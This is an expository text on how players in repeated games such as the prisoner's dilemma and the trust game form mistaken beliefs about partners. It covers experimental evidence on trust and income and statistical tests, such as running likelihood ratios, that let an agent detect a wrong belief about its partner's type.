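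The percentages in the table are uncertain, partly because two of the groups are small, with about 14 defectors and about seven unconditional cooperators. The estimates also depend on the list of types. When Aoyagi and colleagues lengthened the list from ten strategies to sixteen, the average probability that players assigned to unconditional cooperators rose from 14 to 24 percent. The method assumes that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but relaxing this assumption mostly moved probability between strategies that are about equally cooperative. The broad division between people who expect reciprocators and people who expect defectors is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

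### Why different beliefs survive experience

By the end, these people had played between six and twelve supergames, yet those using different strategies still disagreed about what others were like. Aoyagi and colleagues attribute this to what players observe. Tit for tat, grim trigger, the lenient versions of both, and unconditional cooperation all cooperate with one another throughout. Together, 86 percent of players use these strategies, so two such players meet in about 74 percent of supergames. Apart from occasional slips, they see only cooperation in those games, which fits all five strategies and so doesn't contradict their different beliefs.

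Early in the experiment, players overestimated how common grim trigger was and underestimated how common tit for tat was. They didn't correct this with experience, but the error was harmless because someone who means to cooperate should respond to both strategies in the same way.

This explanation doesn't fit the defectors. Most of their partners opened with cooperation, so in most supergames the defectors saw evidence against their belief, but they didn't learn from it. They may have treated each friendly opening as an exception, or they may have paid more attention to the many rounds of mutual defection that followed. The estimate of 100 percent may also exaggerate how firm their belief was.

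Players' beliefs generally followed their experience only loosely. In more than three quarters of cases, a player's belief about round 1 differed by more than 10 points from the cooperation rate that player had encountered. Copying past experience would not have been enough in later rounds, because over a third of players saw a course of play in their last supergame that was new to them.

Players may also have judged others by themselves. Grim-trigger players thought 80 percent of others played grim trigger, when 18 percent did, and unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors overestimated their own numbers even more. Aoyagi and colleagues connect this to the false-consensus effect. But part of the pattern could arise without projection, because someone who expects others to defect has a good reason to defect. Unconditional cooperators expected others to be like them even though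 this belief gave them a reason to defect, which looks like projection. In the finite game, by contrast, players who began defecting in round 6 were almost certain that others would begin in round 7, so they were choosing the best reply to what they expected. Tit-for-tat players, the largest group in the indefinite game, underestimated their own share.

### Too much optimism before a known end

In the finite game, most players cooperated at first and planned to defect near the end. About 30 percent planned to start defecting in round 7, 22 percent in round 8 and 8 percent in round 6. Given what everyone actually did, round 6 was the best time to start. Hardly anyone expected a partner to defect that early, so for most players the best plan given their beliefs was to wait longer.

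From these estimates, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that, for 80 percent of subjects, the best response to their own beliefs involves more cooperation than the best response to actual play. That 80 percent includes the 12 percent who always defected, even though the best response to their beliefs was to cooperate until the last round. But the share who actually chose a strategy more cooperative than defecting from round 6 was similar, at just under 80 percent.

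Most players lost little by being optimistic. Those who waited until round 7 to defect earned 97 percent of what the best strategy would have earned, and those who waited until round 8 earned 90 percent. Constant defection earned only 64 percent. Because so many people held the same optimistic belief, cooperation lasted for most of the game, as it does in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

Players did learn, but slowly. Their average estimate of the share of others who would start defecting in round 7 rose from 6 to 30 percent during the experiment. Over the same period, more players began to defect early, so the behavior they were trying to predict kept changing. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same game by Embrey and colleagues, in which the usual round for cooperation to break down became only about one round earlier with every ten supergames.

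### Choosing a strategy and stating a belief about it

Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants directly about other players' types. The 394 participants, students at Purdue University, played 25 supergames with changing partners. At the start of each, they chose one of ten strategies, and a computer played it for them. In the first and last supergames, they also estimated the share of other players who had chosen each strategy. Before the first, they could practise only against themselves, so their initial estimates show what people believe before they have played anyone else.

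The continuation probability was 0.75. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Each player got 25 for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation, depending on the group. The earlier calculation shows how much the payoff for mutual cooperation affects the choice between conditional cooperation and constant defection.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Loss from offering cooperation to a defector | Loss from defecting on grim trigger | Belief in grim trigger needed to cooperate |
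|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 3 | 81% |
| 40 | 13 | 35 | 27% |
| 48 | 13 | 67 | 16% |

With a payoff of 32, too much trust is the more expensive error. With 40 or 48, too much distrust is.

Participants responded strongly to these incentives. Gill and Rosokha found that 68 percent chose a strategy that starts with defection in the first supergame when cooperation paid 32, and 30 percent did when it paid 48. Participants' expectations of others changed less, so they were too optimistic about others when cooperation paid little and about right when it paid well. They seem to have understood how a low reward affected their own choice better than how it would affect everyone else's.

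This optimism should have done little damage, because in the group with the lowest reward, constant defection was the best or nearly the best strategy for 97 percent of participants, given their own beliefs. But the more optimistic participants often failed to notice this and chose strategies that didn't suit their beliefs. When the reward for cooperation was 48, the pessimists made the opposite mistake, often overlooking lenient strategies that were a good choice even given their low expectations.

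Participants with more accurate beliefs had higher expected earnings in the first supergame, as did those who were better at choosing a strategy to suit their beliefs. As in the earlier examples, a more accurate belief raises earnings only if it leads to a different choice.

Only a quarter of participants picked the best strategy for their stated beliefs, but half came within about 3 percent of its payoff. The stated beliefs may be spread slightly too evenly across strategies, because Gill and Rosokha rewarded accuracy with money instead of chances to win a prize. With money rewards, a cautious person can reduce risk by spreading probability over more strategies. Gill and Rosokha chose money because it was easier to explain, and they expected the distortion to be small with ten strategies.

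### Learning different lessons from the same partners

Participants' beliefs became more accurate over the 25 supergames, but their first beliefs, stated before they had met anyone, still predicted how much they cooperated throughout the experiment.

Gill and Rosokha also asked ten survey questions at the start to measure how trusting participants were. In the first supergame, they found no evidence that trusting people's behavior or expectations differed from those of others. By the last supergame, trusting people were more optimistic, and they cooperated more on average over the experiment. The difference arose because trusting people responded more strongly when a partner cooperated, while distrustful people responded more strongly when a partner did not.

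An invented example shows how far this can separate two people's beliefs. Both start out thinking that half of all partners reciprocate, and each then meets six cooperative and six uncooperative partners. The trusting person raises the estimate by 6 percentage points after each good experience and lowers it by 2 after each bad one, while the distrustful person raises it by 2 and lowers it by 6. After twelve partners, the trusting person thinks 74 percent of partners reciprocate and the distrustful person thinks 26 percent do, although both have seen the same evidence and their original estimate was correct. If mutual cooperation pays 40, the distrustful person's estimate is now slightly below the 27 percent needed to cooperate.

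In this kind of learning, people weigh the same evidence differently, whereas the agents in the earlier theorems used Bayes' rule correctly but lacked evidence or had the wrong list of types. Gill and Rosokha controlled for several other traits, including kindness and anxiety, and for scores on a reasoning test. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to be trusting, so some unmeasured trait might still explain the pattern.

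### The trust game and the right amount of trust

Laboratory experiments let researchers set the payoffs, match partners at random and observe every move. But a session lasts about an hour and pays a few dozen dollars, and participants can't choose their partners. Researchers have to look at income outside the laboratory to find out whether misplaced trust or distrust affects a person's standard of living.

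The usual model for this question is the *trust game*, in which only one side takes a risk. A sender receives some money, say 10, and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to give back. Suppose honest receivers return half of the tripled amount and dishonest ones keep everything. A sender who passes all 10 then gets back 15 from an honest receiver and nothing from a dishonest one, so the sender gains on average if more than two thirds of receivers are honest.

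Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, use a similar model to explain differences in income. An investor puts an amount $S$ into a venture that a partner runs. Honest partners return an agreed share of the proceeds, and cheaters take everything. The investor believes that a share $\tau$ of partners are honest, while the true share is $\pi$. More trusting investors put in more, and average income is highest when $\tau = \pi$. If an honest partner returns $4\sqrt{S}$, for example, the investor does best by its own belief to invest $4\tau^2$. The loss from a wrong belief is then

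$$4(\tau - \pi)^2.$$

In this game, the investor loses something from any wrong belief, because the amount invested can be adjusted, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a wrong belief is harmless until it crosses a threshold. The loss is very small for small errors. An investor who is wrong by 10 percentage points loses 0.04, and one who is wrong by 50 points loses 1.

Butler and colleagues tested the model's prediction with the European Social Survey, using answers from about 102,000 people in 32 countries. The survey asks whether most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10. After controlling for education, age, family background, attitudes to risk and other differences, they found that income rose with trust up to about 7 and then fell. People near the bottom of the scale had incomes 14 percent below the peak, about the same as the gap between people with and without a college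 degree. People who answered 10 had incomes 7.3 percent below the peak.

Per point on the scale, too much trust and too little reduce income about equally, by a little over 2 percent. The total loss is larger at the bottom of the scale because the peak is much nearer to the top. In many of the calculated examples, by contrast, distrust is the more costly error. Distrust also seems to be the more common mistake, since Butler and colleagues estimate that in a country where the average answer is 5, income is highest for people who answer between 6 and 7.

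They also estimate how much income each person loses, allowing partners' honesty and the cost of an error to vary between individuals. Most people's beliefs are good enough to avoid a large loss. For 10 percent, the estimated loss exceeds 13 percent of the income they would otherwise have. Nobody can observe what these people would have earned with better beliefs, so the figure depends on the model being right.

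### Does trust change income, or income change trust?

Richer people may become more trusting because they have more friends or meet more reliable people. This could explain why income and trust rise together up to a trust level of 7, but not why the most trusting people earn less. Butler and colleagues therefore argue that reverse causation is unlikely to explain the whole curve. However, two separate causes could still produce the curve, one for each side of the peak.

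To deal with this, Butler and colleagues use the trust of emigrants' children. Parents tend to pass their beliefs about other people to their children, and the incomes of people in Spain shouldn't affect what the children of Spanish emigrants believe in other countries. For a person at the tenth percentile of trust in Spain, the researchers use the trust level at the tenth percentile among those children to predict the person's own trust. With this method, the estimated peak hardly moves, from 8.7 to 8.5.

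This test is weaker than it seems. The researchers match each person by their own rank in the trust distribution. If a higher income makes someone more trusting, it also raises their rank, and with it the matched value that is supposed to be free of income's influence, so it isn't surprising that the result barely changes. The estimate that 10 percent of people lose more than 13 percent of their income has the same weakness because it uses the same matching method.

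Other checks are more convincing. The few people who answer 10 might be unusual in some other way, but such answers are common in Sweden, where a separate survey of about 39,000 people shows the same rise and fall, with incomes peaking at 9 and 7.7 percent lower at 10. The pattern also appears among young and old Swedes, men and women, and entrepreneurs and employees. In the European data, incomes peak at a higher level of trust in countries where people trust each other more, as expected if the best belief is the one that matches how honest the population is.

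Butler and colleagues also report that experimental findings support their account. Experiments can help establish the direction of cause, because money earned in a session can't have shaped the beliefs people held when they arrived. The evidence for the size of the losses is weaker than the evidence for the shape of the curve. Experiments can't confirm that wrong beliefs lower household income by 14 percent, and the survey compares one person's trust with the income of the whole household. Researchers also disagree about whether the trust question measures beliefs alone or also generosity and willingness to take risks.

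Butler and colleagues consider several reasons why people might trust too much or too little. Swindlers may seek out trusting people, but that would explain only why the most trusting do badly. Projection could explain why both the most and the least trusting do badly. If parents teach their children how honest to be, and the children grow up assuming that others are like them, then honest people will trust too much and dishonest people too little.

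### Why distrust is harder to unlearn

When people who trust too much are cheated, they get evidence that could correct their beliefs. The European survey asked whether a bank, a food seller, a seller of second-hand goods or a repairman had cheated people in the past five years. Being cheated makes people less trusting, so simply comparing how often trusting and distrustful people were cheated can mislead. Butler and colleagues tried to separate this effect from any effect of trust on the chance of being cheated, and found that trusting people were more likely to be cheated in all of these dealings.

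People who trust too little get no such evidence. In the trust game above, suppose 80 percent of receivers are honest but a sender thinks only half are. The sender keeps the 10 each time, although sending it would return 12 on average, and never learns what any receiver would have done. The sender loses an average of 2 per partner for as long as the belief lasts. If instead only half of receivers are honest and a sender thinks 95 percent are, that sender loses an average of 2.5 per partner but sees half of them keep the money and should soon stop sending.

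Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this explanation in 2010. They showed people short videos of strangers and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in an economic game. People generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Some participants then learned what a stranger had done only if they had chosen to trust that stranger, as in ordinary life. Others learned what every stranger had done, and they became less cynical than the first group.

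One-sided feedback can't be the only source of excessive distrust. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a player who defects sees whether the partner opened by cooperating. Players in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment saw a partner's opening move in every supergame, yet after many supergames they still underestimated how often strangers would start by cooperating. Their estimates rose, but other players were also becoming more cooperative, and the estimates stayed too low.

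## Detecting a mistaken belief during repeated play

People in the experiments could see evidence against their beliefs in game after game and still not correct those beliefs. To notice a mistake, an agent has to compare its partner's moves with the moves it expected, and updating a posterior doesn't include that comparison.

A posterior only ranks the listed types against each other. Albrecht and colleagues stress that a posterior concentrated on one type doesn't show that the partner is of that type, only that the other listed types have become improbable. An earlier section described an agent that lists a 90 percent cooperator and a 30 percent cooperator, and whose partner really cooperates 60 percent of the time. If that agent starts from even odds and sees 23 cooperative moves and 16 defections, it becomes 99.7 percent sure that it faces the 30 percent type. Yet a partner of that type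 would cooperate 23 or more times in 39 rounds only about once in 6,000 games. The agent is confident because the record fits the other type even worse, since a 90 percent cooperator would defect 16 or more times only about once in 2.5 million games.

### Comparing the partner with a simulated one

An agent can treat its belief about a partner's type as a hypothesis and test whether the partner's moves are plausible under it, instead of asking which type fits best. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes some earlier methods that compare the predicted frequency of each action with its average frequency over a window of recent rounds. This comparison is too crude for a type whose predicted action probabilities change from round to round, and the designer has to decide how large a difference is too large.

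Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a five-round example in which each player has three actions. For each round, the table shows the action the partner took and the probabilities that the agent's hypothesis gave to the partner's actions 1, 2 and 3. The simulated actions and the scores are additions to their example, to show how the test works.

| Round | Predicted probabilities | Partner's action | Score | Simulated action | Score |
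|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can't reject the hypothesis outright, because the partner never took an action with a predicted probability of zero. The agent has to judge whether the five actions together are too unlikely under that hypothesis.

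The agent first simulates a partner by drawing an action at random each round from the hypothesised probabilities, given the same history that the real partner faced. It then scores both records. The score in the table is the action's predicted probability divided by that of the most likely action in the same round. The real partner's scores average 0.47 and the simulated partner's average 0.92. After every round, the agent subtracts the simulated partner's average so far from the real partner's. The average of these differences is −0.56.

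Next, the agent estimates how large a difference chance alone could produce. It simulates the hypothesised type many more times, typically 50, and compares each new record with the first simulated one. Both records in each comparison come from the hypothesised type, so the differences show what to expect if the hypothesis is true. The agent fits a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided in early rounds. It rejects the hypothesis if the real partner's difference lies far enough out on the curve.

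With only five rounds, we can directly calculate the probability of a score this low. A partner of the hypothesised type would average 0.47 or less in about one in 300 games, so the record is strong evidence against the hypothesis, even though each action was possible under it.

Albrecht and colleagues reject a hypothesis when the curve's height at the observed difference is less than 1 percent of its height at the peak. They call this ratio a p-value, but a p-value is normally the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. On an ordinary bell curve, the height drops to 1 percent of the peak at about three standard deviations, where the usual two-sided p-value is 0.24 percent. The test therefore rejects hypotheses less often than the 1 percent figure suggests.

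An agent can apply the test to a single type or to its whole belief. To test the whole belief, it averages the types' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and treats the result as one type. If a type's forecasts are always certain, as tit for tat's are, the agent doesn't need a statistical test, because a single move that differs from the forecast refutes the type.

### Choosing what to score

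The test can detect only the kinds of error that affect its scores. Albrecht and colleagues used three scores, the first of which is in the table. The second measures how close the predicted probability of the partner's action is to the probabilities of the actions the type would typically take. The third compares how often each action occurs overall with its average predicted probability.

Suppose an agent believes its partner chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, but the partner actually alternates between cooperation and defection. The hypothesis gives each move a probability of one half in every round, so any record of play gets a perfect mark on the first two scores. The third score compares only overall frequencies, which match. An agent that also counted how often the partner repeats its last move would soon notice the pattern. Albrecht and colleagues let the user choose the scores,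 and they combine several because no single score they know of detects every error.

They first tried the test on partners whose action probabilities were random and unrelated to anything the agent did. They ran 1,000 games of 10,000 rounds, giving the agent a true hypothesis in half the games and a false one in the other half. With most combinations of scores, the test correctly kept true hypotheses and rejected false ones in nearly 100 percent of rounds, whether there were 2, 10 or 20 actions. With 10 extra simulations instead of 50, it was right in about 90 percent of rounds. The test rarely rejected a false hypothesis when it used only the third score, because over many rounds all these random partners take each action about equally often.

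Results were worse with partners that reacted to the agent. Albrecht and colleagues used the 78 games and the three methods of generating types from their study of priors. The test still generally accepted true hypotheses, but results for false ones were mixed. The agent's own play often never led to the situations in which a false hypothesis was wrong. When the agent chose its moves at random, the test detected many more errors, especially with decision trees, whose branches correspond to the agent's past moves. It still missed many errors with neural networks, partly because two different networks can behave almost identically.

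These accuracy figures are less reassuring for short games because they are averages over 10,000 rounds. A test that needed 100 rounds to reject a false hypothesis could still score 99 percent, but with a continuation probability of 0.9, almost every game would have ended by then. The test also assumes that the agent sees everything its partner reacts to. If the partner acts on private information or misperceives a move, the agent may reject a true hypothesis.

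### The problem with checking every round

An agent that tests a true belief after every round is more likely to reject it by mistake than one that tests it only once. Suppose an agent correctly believes that its partner cooperates 90 percent of the time. It rejects this belief when seeing at least as many defections as it has seen would have a probability of 5 percent or less if the belief were true. If it checks only once, after 20 rounds, it wrongly rejects the belief in 4.3 percent of games. If it checks after each of the 20 rounds, it does so in 9.1 percent. If the game never ended and the agent kept checking, it would be certain to reject the belief eventually.

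Albrecht and colleagues measure accuracy by round rather than by game, so their figures don't reveal this problem. A test that is right in 99 percent of rounds is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds, and one wrong rejection may make an agent abandon a good plan. They suggest acting only if the agent *persistently* rejects its hypothesis, and combining p-values with other evidence. Waiting for repeated rejections should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't set a limit on them.

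### A running likelihood ratio

An agent can set such a limit by comparing its belief with a specific alternative. After each move, it divides the move's probability under the alternative by the move's probability under its belief, and multiplies these ratios together as the game goes on.

Suppose the agent believes that its partner cooperates 90 percent of the time and tests this against an alternative of 60 percent. A cooperative move multiplies the ratio by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$, and a defection multiplies it by $0.4/0.1 = 4$. If the belief is true, the average factor is

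$$0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.$$

The ratio then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler can't have more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would average more than 1, which is impossible with fair bets. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939, and statisticians call it *Ville's inequality*:

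$$\Pr(\text{the ratio ever reaches } k) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

An agent that rejects its belief when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a true belief, however long it plays and however often it checks. In the example, the chance of a false alarm in the first 20 rounds is 2.4 percent.

If the partner really cooperates 60 percent of the time, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

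$$0.6 \ln \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \ln 4 \approx 0.311$$

per round. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the ratio reaches 20 after about ten rounds. Chance makes the time vary. The ratio gets there within nine rounds in 55 percent of games and within 19 rounds in 87 percent. For this protection against false alarms, the agent usually has to wait for one more defection than it would if it checked p-values.

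The limit on false alarms holds whatever alternative the agent chooses, but a badly chosen alternative can leave a false belief undetected. If the partner cooperates 80 percent of the time, the ratio tends towards zero because 90 percent is closer to the truth than 60 percent. To avoid this, the agent can split its initial stake of 1 between two alternatives, such as 60 and 80 percent, and add the two ratios. The sum is still a fair bet. This delays rejection of the belief by about two rounds against a 60 percent partner, but it also lets the agent detect an 80 percent partner in about 83 rounds. The alternative can also be a learning rule that adjusts its forecasts, as long as it fixes each forecast before seeing the move.

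To test a list of types, the agent can keep a separate ratio for each type and reject the list only when every ratio has reached 20. If the true type is on the list, its ratio has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20. With the list at the start of this section and an alternative of 60 percent, the agent would reject the 90 percent type after about ten rounds and the 30 percent type after about 16. If it only updated its posterior, it would become 99 percent sure of the wrong type after about 39 rounds.

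### Watching payoffs instead of moves

An agent can detect some mistaken beliefs by re-examining its beliefs whenever it earns less than it expected. For example, an agent with a critical type set keeps failing at a task that it expects to complete in the next round. If an agent can't observe its partner's moves, payoffs may be the only evidence it has.

But a payoff shortfall reveals only excessive optimism. The pessimist in the earlier example believed that 4 percent of partners were reciprocators when half were, and it earned more than it expected. It could discover the error quickly by testing its belief against its partners' opening moves. Against an alternative of 50 percent, each cooperative opening multiplies the likelihood ratio by 12.5, and each defection multiplies it by 0.52. Two cooperative openings among the first five partners are enough to push the ratio past 20, and the pessimist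 has an 81 percent chance of seeing at least two. It could also treat unexpectedly high payoffs as a warning, but an agent doing better than expected may not think to look for a mistake.

Testing a belief against another agent's moves can reveal errors that don't affect which action is best. For example, an agent that mistakes a random player for an unconditional defector will eventually reject that belief, but defecting is the best reply to both types. Before it changes its plan, the agent should therefore check whether another action would be better against any plausible alternative type.

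### What a probe is worth

All of these tests use whatever evidence the agent's ordinary play produces. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, call this approach passive and contrast it with a 1999 method by David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch, in which the agent deliberately explores its partner's behaviour. They note that this exploration takes a lot of computation and restricts the types the agent can consider, for instance to simple machines that never act at random.

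Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that exploration could significantly improve the results of an agent that learns models of its opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a later version, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) had the agent keep a probability for each of several models and judge every action by both what it would earn in the long run and what it would reveal about the opponent. This method did better than other ways of exploring.

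The value of a probe depends on whether its result could change what the agent does. A pessimist might believe there is a 4 percent chance that its partner plays suspicious tit for tat and a 96 percent chance that it always defects, and expect 10 from defecting. If it could learn its partner's type without losing any payoff, it would expect $0.04 \times 27 + 0.96 \times 10 = 10.68$, so the information is worth 0.68 to it. The two-round test described earlier would lower its payoff by 1.9 against a defector, or by 1.82 on average under its own beliefs, so it doesn't run the test.

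The pessimist values the probe using the belief that the probe is meant to check. If half of such partners really play suspicious tit for tat, the information is worth 8.5. One remedy is for the agent to do a small amount of probing whatever it believes. With these payoffs, testing each partner once lowers the agent's payoff by at most 1.9 on average and can prevent a loss of 17. This would be a bad policy where being exploited causes a very large loss, or where the probe is a defection that grim trigger would punish forever.

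Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that add the value of information to the payoff they expect from each action. They tested them in a game in which both players always receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
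| Agent plays 3 | −20 | 0 | 10 |

The players do best if they both choose 1 or both choose 3, but they are penalized if one chooses 1 and the other 3. They can avoid the risk by settling for 2. The players didn't know the payoffs at first, which varied randomly around the values in the table.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compared their agents with three methods that use optimistic exploration to push players towards the best outcome. The discount factor was 0.95, which weights future payoffs as a 95% chance of continuing after each round would. The optimistic methods reached a best outcome in nearly all of their 30 runs, while one version of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agent did so in 25 runs and the other in only 14. Yet both versions earned significantly more in total, because the optimistic players incurred so many penalties on the way.

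Settling for less can be sensible. With this discount factor, earning 10 in every round is worth 200 and earning 2 is worth 40. The difference of 160 equals eight penalties of 20 but is less than two penalties of 100. When Chalkiadakis and Boutilier raised the penalty to 100 and gave their agents good prior information about the payoffs, the agents settled for 2 in about three quarters of runs. They still earned much more than agents using the other methods.

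Weighing information this way didn't always give the best results. A general learning algorithm with no special method of exploration reached a best outcome in every run with the smaller penalty, and it out-earned one of the two new versions when players cared less about the future. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge that a bad prior or unlucky early results can easily mislead their agents, but they note that being willing to give up on an unpromising option also helps the agents avoid drastic penalties. The experiments involved players with identical interests, so they don't show how probing works against a partner that might exploit it.

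### How people read a record of play

In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) tested how well people can work out a strategy from its moves. They showed 46 participants nine records of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and asked them to draw a diagram of the strategy that had most likely produced one player's moves. The diagrams could have up to five states, each with an action and a rule for choosing the next state. The table shows how many participants drew each strategy that fit the record, leaving out one record that contained an error.

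| Strategies that fit the record | Participants who drew them |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 40 |
| Unconditional defection | 39 |
| Tit for tat | 23 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 24 |
| Cooperate three times, then defect | 17 |
| Grim trigger; cooperate four times, then defect | 23; 4 |
| Grim trigger; tit for tat; cooperate four times, then defect | 21; 11; 1 |
| Grim trigger; tit for tat | 18; 12 |

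When several strategies fit a record equally well, participants preferred those that punish defection to those that simply count rounds. They also chose grim trigger more often than tit for tat, but in the record where only those two fit, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Some participants saw punishment even where the record ruled it out. In one record, a player cooperated for three rounds and then always defected. The other player also first defected in round 4, but the moves were simultaneous, so the first player's switch to defection couldn't have been retaliation. Twelve participants still drew grim trigger.

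This tendency could cause large losses in a real game. In an earlier example, believing that a tit-for-tat player was using grim trigger raised the loss from 0.7 to 16. But the experiment may exaggerate how strongly people believe in punishing strategies. Participants earned $2 for each move that their diagram reproduced in one randomly chosen record, plus $5 if the diagram matched another participant's. When two strategies fit equally well, participants therefore had a financial reason to choose the one that others were likely to draw.

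Participants also found it hard to allow for errors. In the record that contained an error, grim trigger, tit for tat and counting to four each matched all but one move. Only 13 participants drew one of these three, while 33 drew a strategy outside the set that Cusson and Engle-Warnick had in mind, usually a more complicated one. They seem to have been trying to explain every move, including the error.

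Statistical methods can also estimate players' strategies. An abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar* describes an experiment in which participants designed strategies to play for them, so the researchers could compare their statistical estimates with the strategies people had chosen. The estimates were fairly good under certain conditions. Strategies are harder to identify when they involve random choices. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that most participants used strategies that sometimes choose at random, although these became less random over time. One unexpected move from such a partner is weak evidence of a mistaken belief, so an agent needs to consider the whole record of play.

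### After a rejection

An agent that rejects its belief still needs a plan. Albrecht and colleagues mention that it can consider a different set of types or fall back on a default such as a *maximin* strategy, the one that earns the most if the partner does its worst. The agent can also try to learn a new model from the moves it has seen.

If only some types fail the test, the agent can drop those and keep the rest. If they all fail, it needs new ones, and the rounds in which the forecasts failed may suggest which. For example, repeated surprises just after the agent's own defections suggest that the partner responds to defection in a way no listed type does. A type invented to fit the record of past moves will fit it well whether or not it is right, so the agent should test new types on later moves.

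An agent that learns a model of its partner doesn't have to guess the partner's type, but the model has to be able to represent how the partner responds. Fictitious play can't represent this, but a model with a separate cooperation rate for each outcome of the previous round can. The agent then has to estimate four rates instead of one, and it learns about an outcome only when that outcome occurs.

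Playing safe can be the worst choice, though it is the most tempting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin strategy is constant defection, which guarantees an expected total of 10 when the continuation probability is 0.9. An agent that discovers its belief is wrong and then defects forever ends up in the same position as the pessimist. Tit for tat is often a better fallback. It earns at least 9 whatever the partner does, and 30 with any partner that starts by cooperating and keeps cooperating in return. However, constant defection is much safer if the payoff for being exploited is −20 instead of 0. It still guarantees 10, whereas tit for tat gets an expected total of about −82 against a partner that alternates between defection and cooperation, because that partner exploits it every second round.

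### Errors that leave no trace

No passive test can separate two types that would make the same moves in every situation that play reaches. If an agent mistakenly believes that a suspicious tit-for-tat player is an unconditional defector, and always defects, all its predictions are correct and the likelihood ratio between the two types is still 1 after a thousand rounds.

Even probing can't expose a partner that has a reason to hide its type. The rational player in Kreps and colleagues' model, for example, would answer an early probe just as tit for tat would, so the agent can't tell the two apart until the partner defects.
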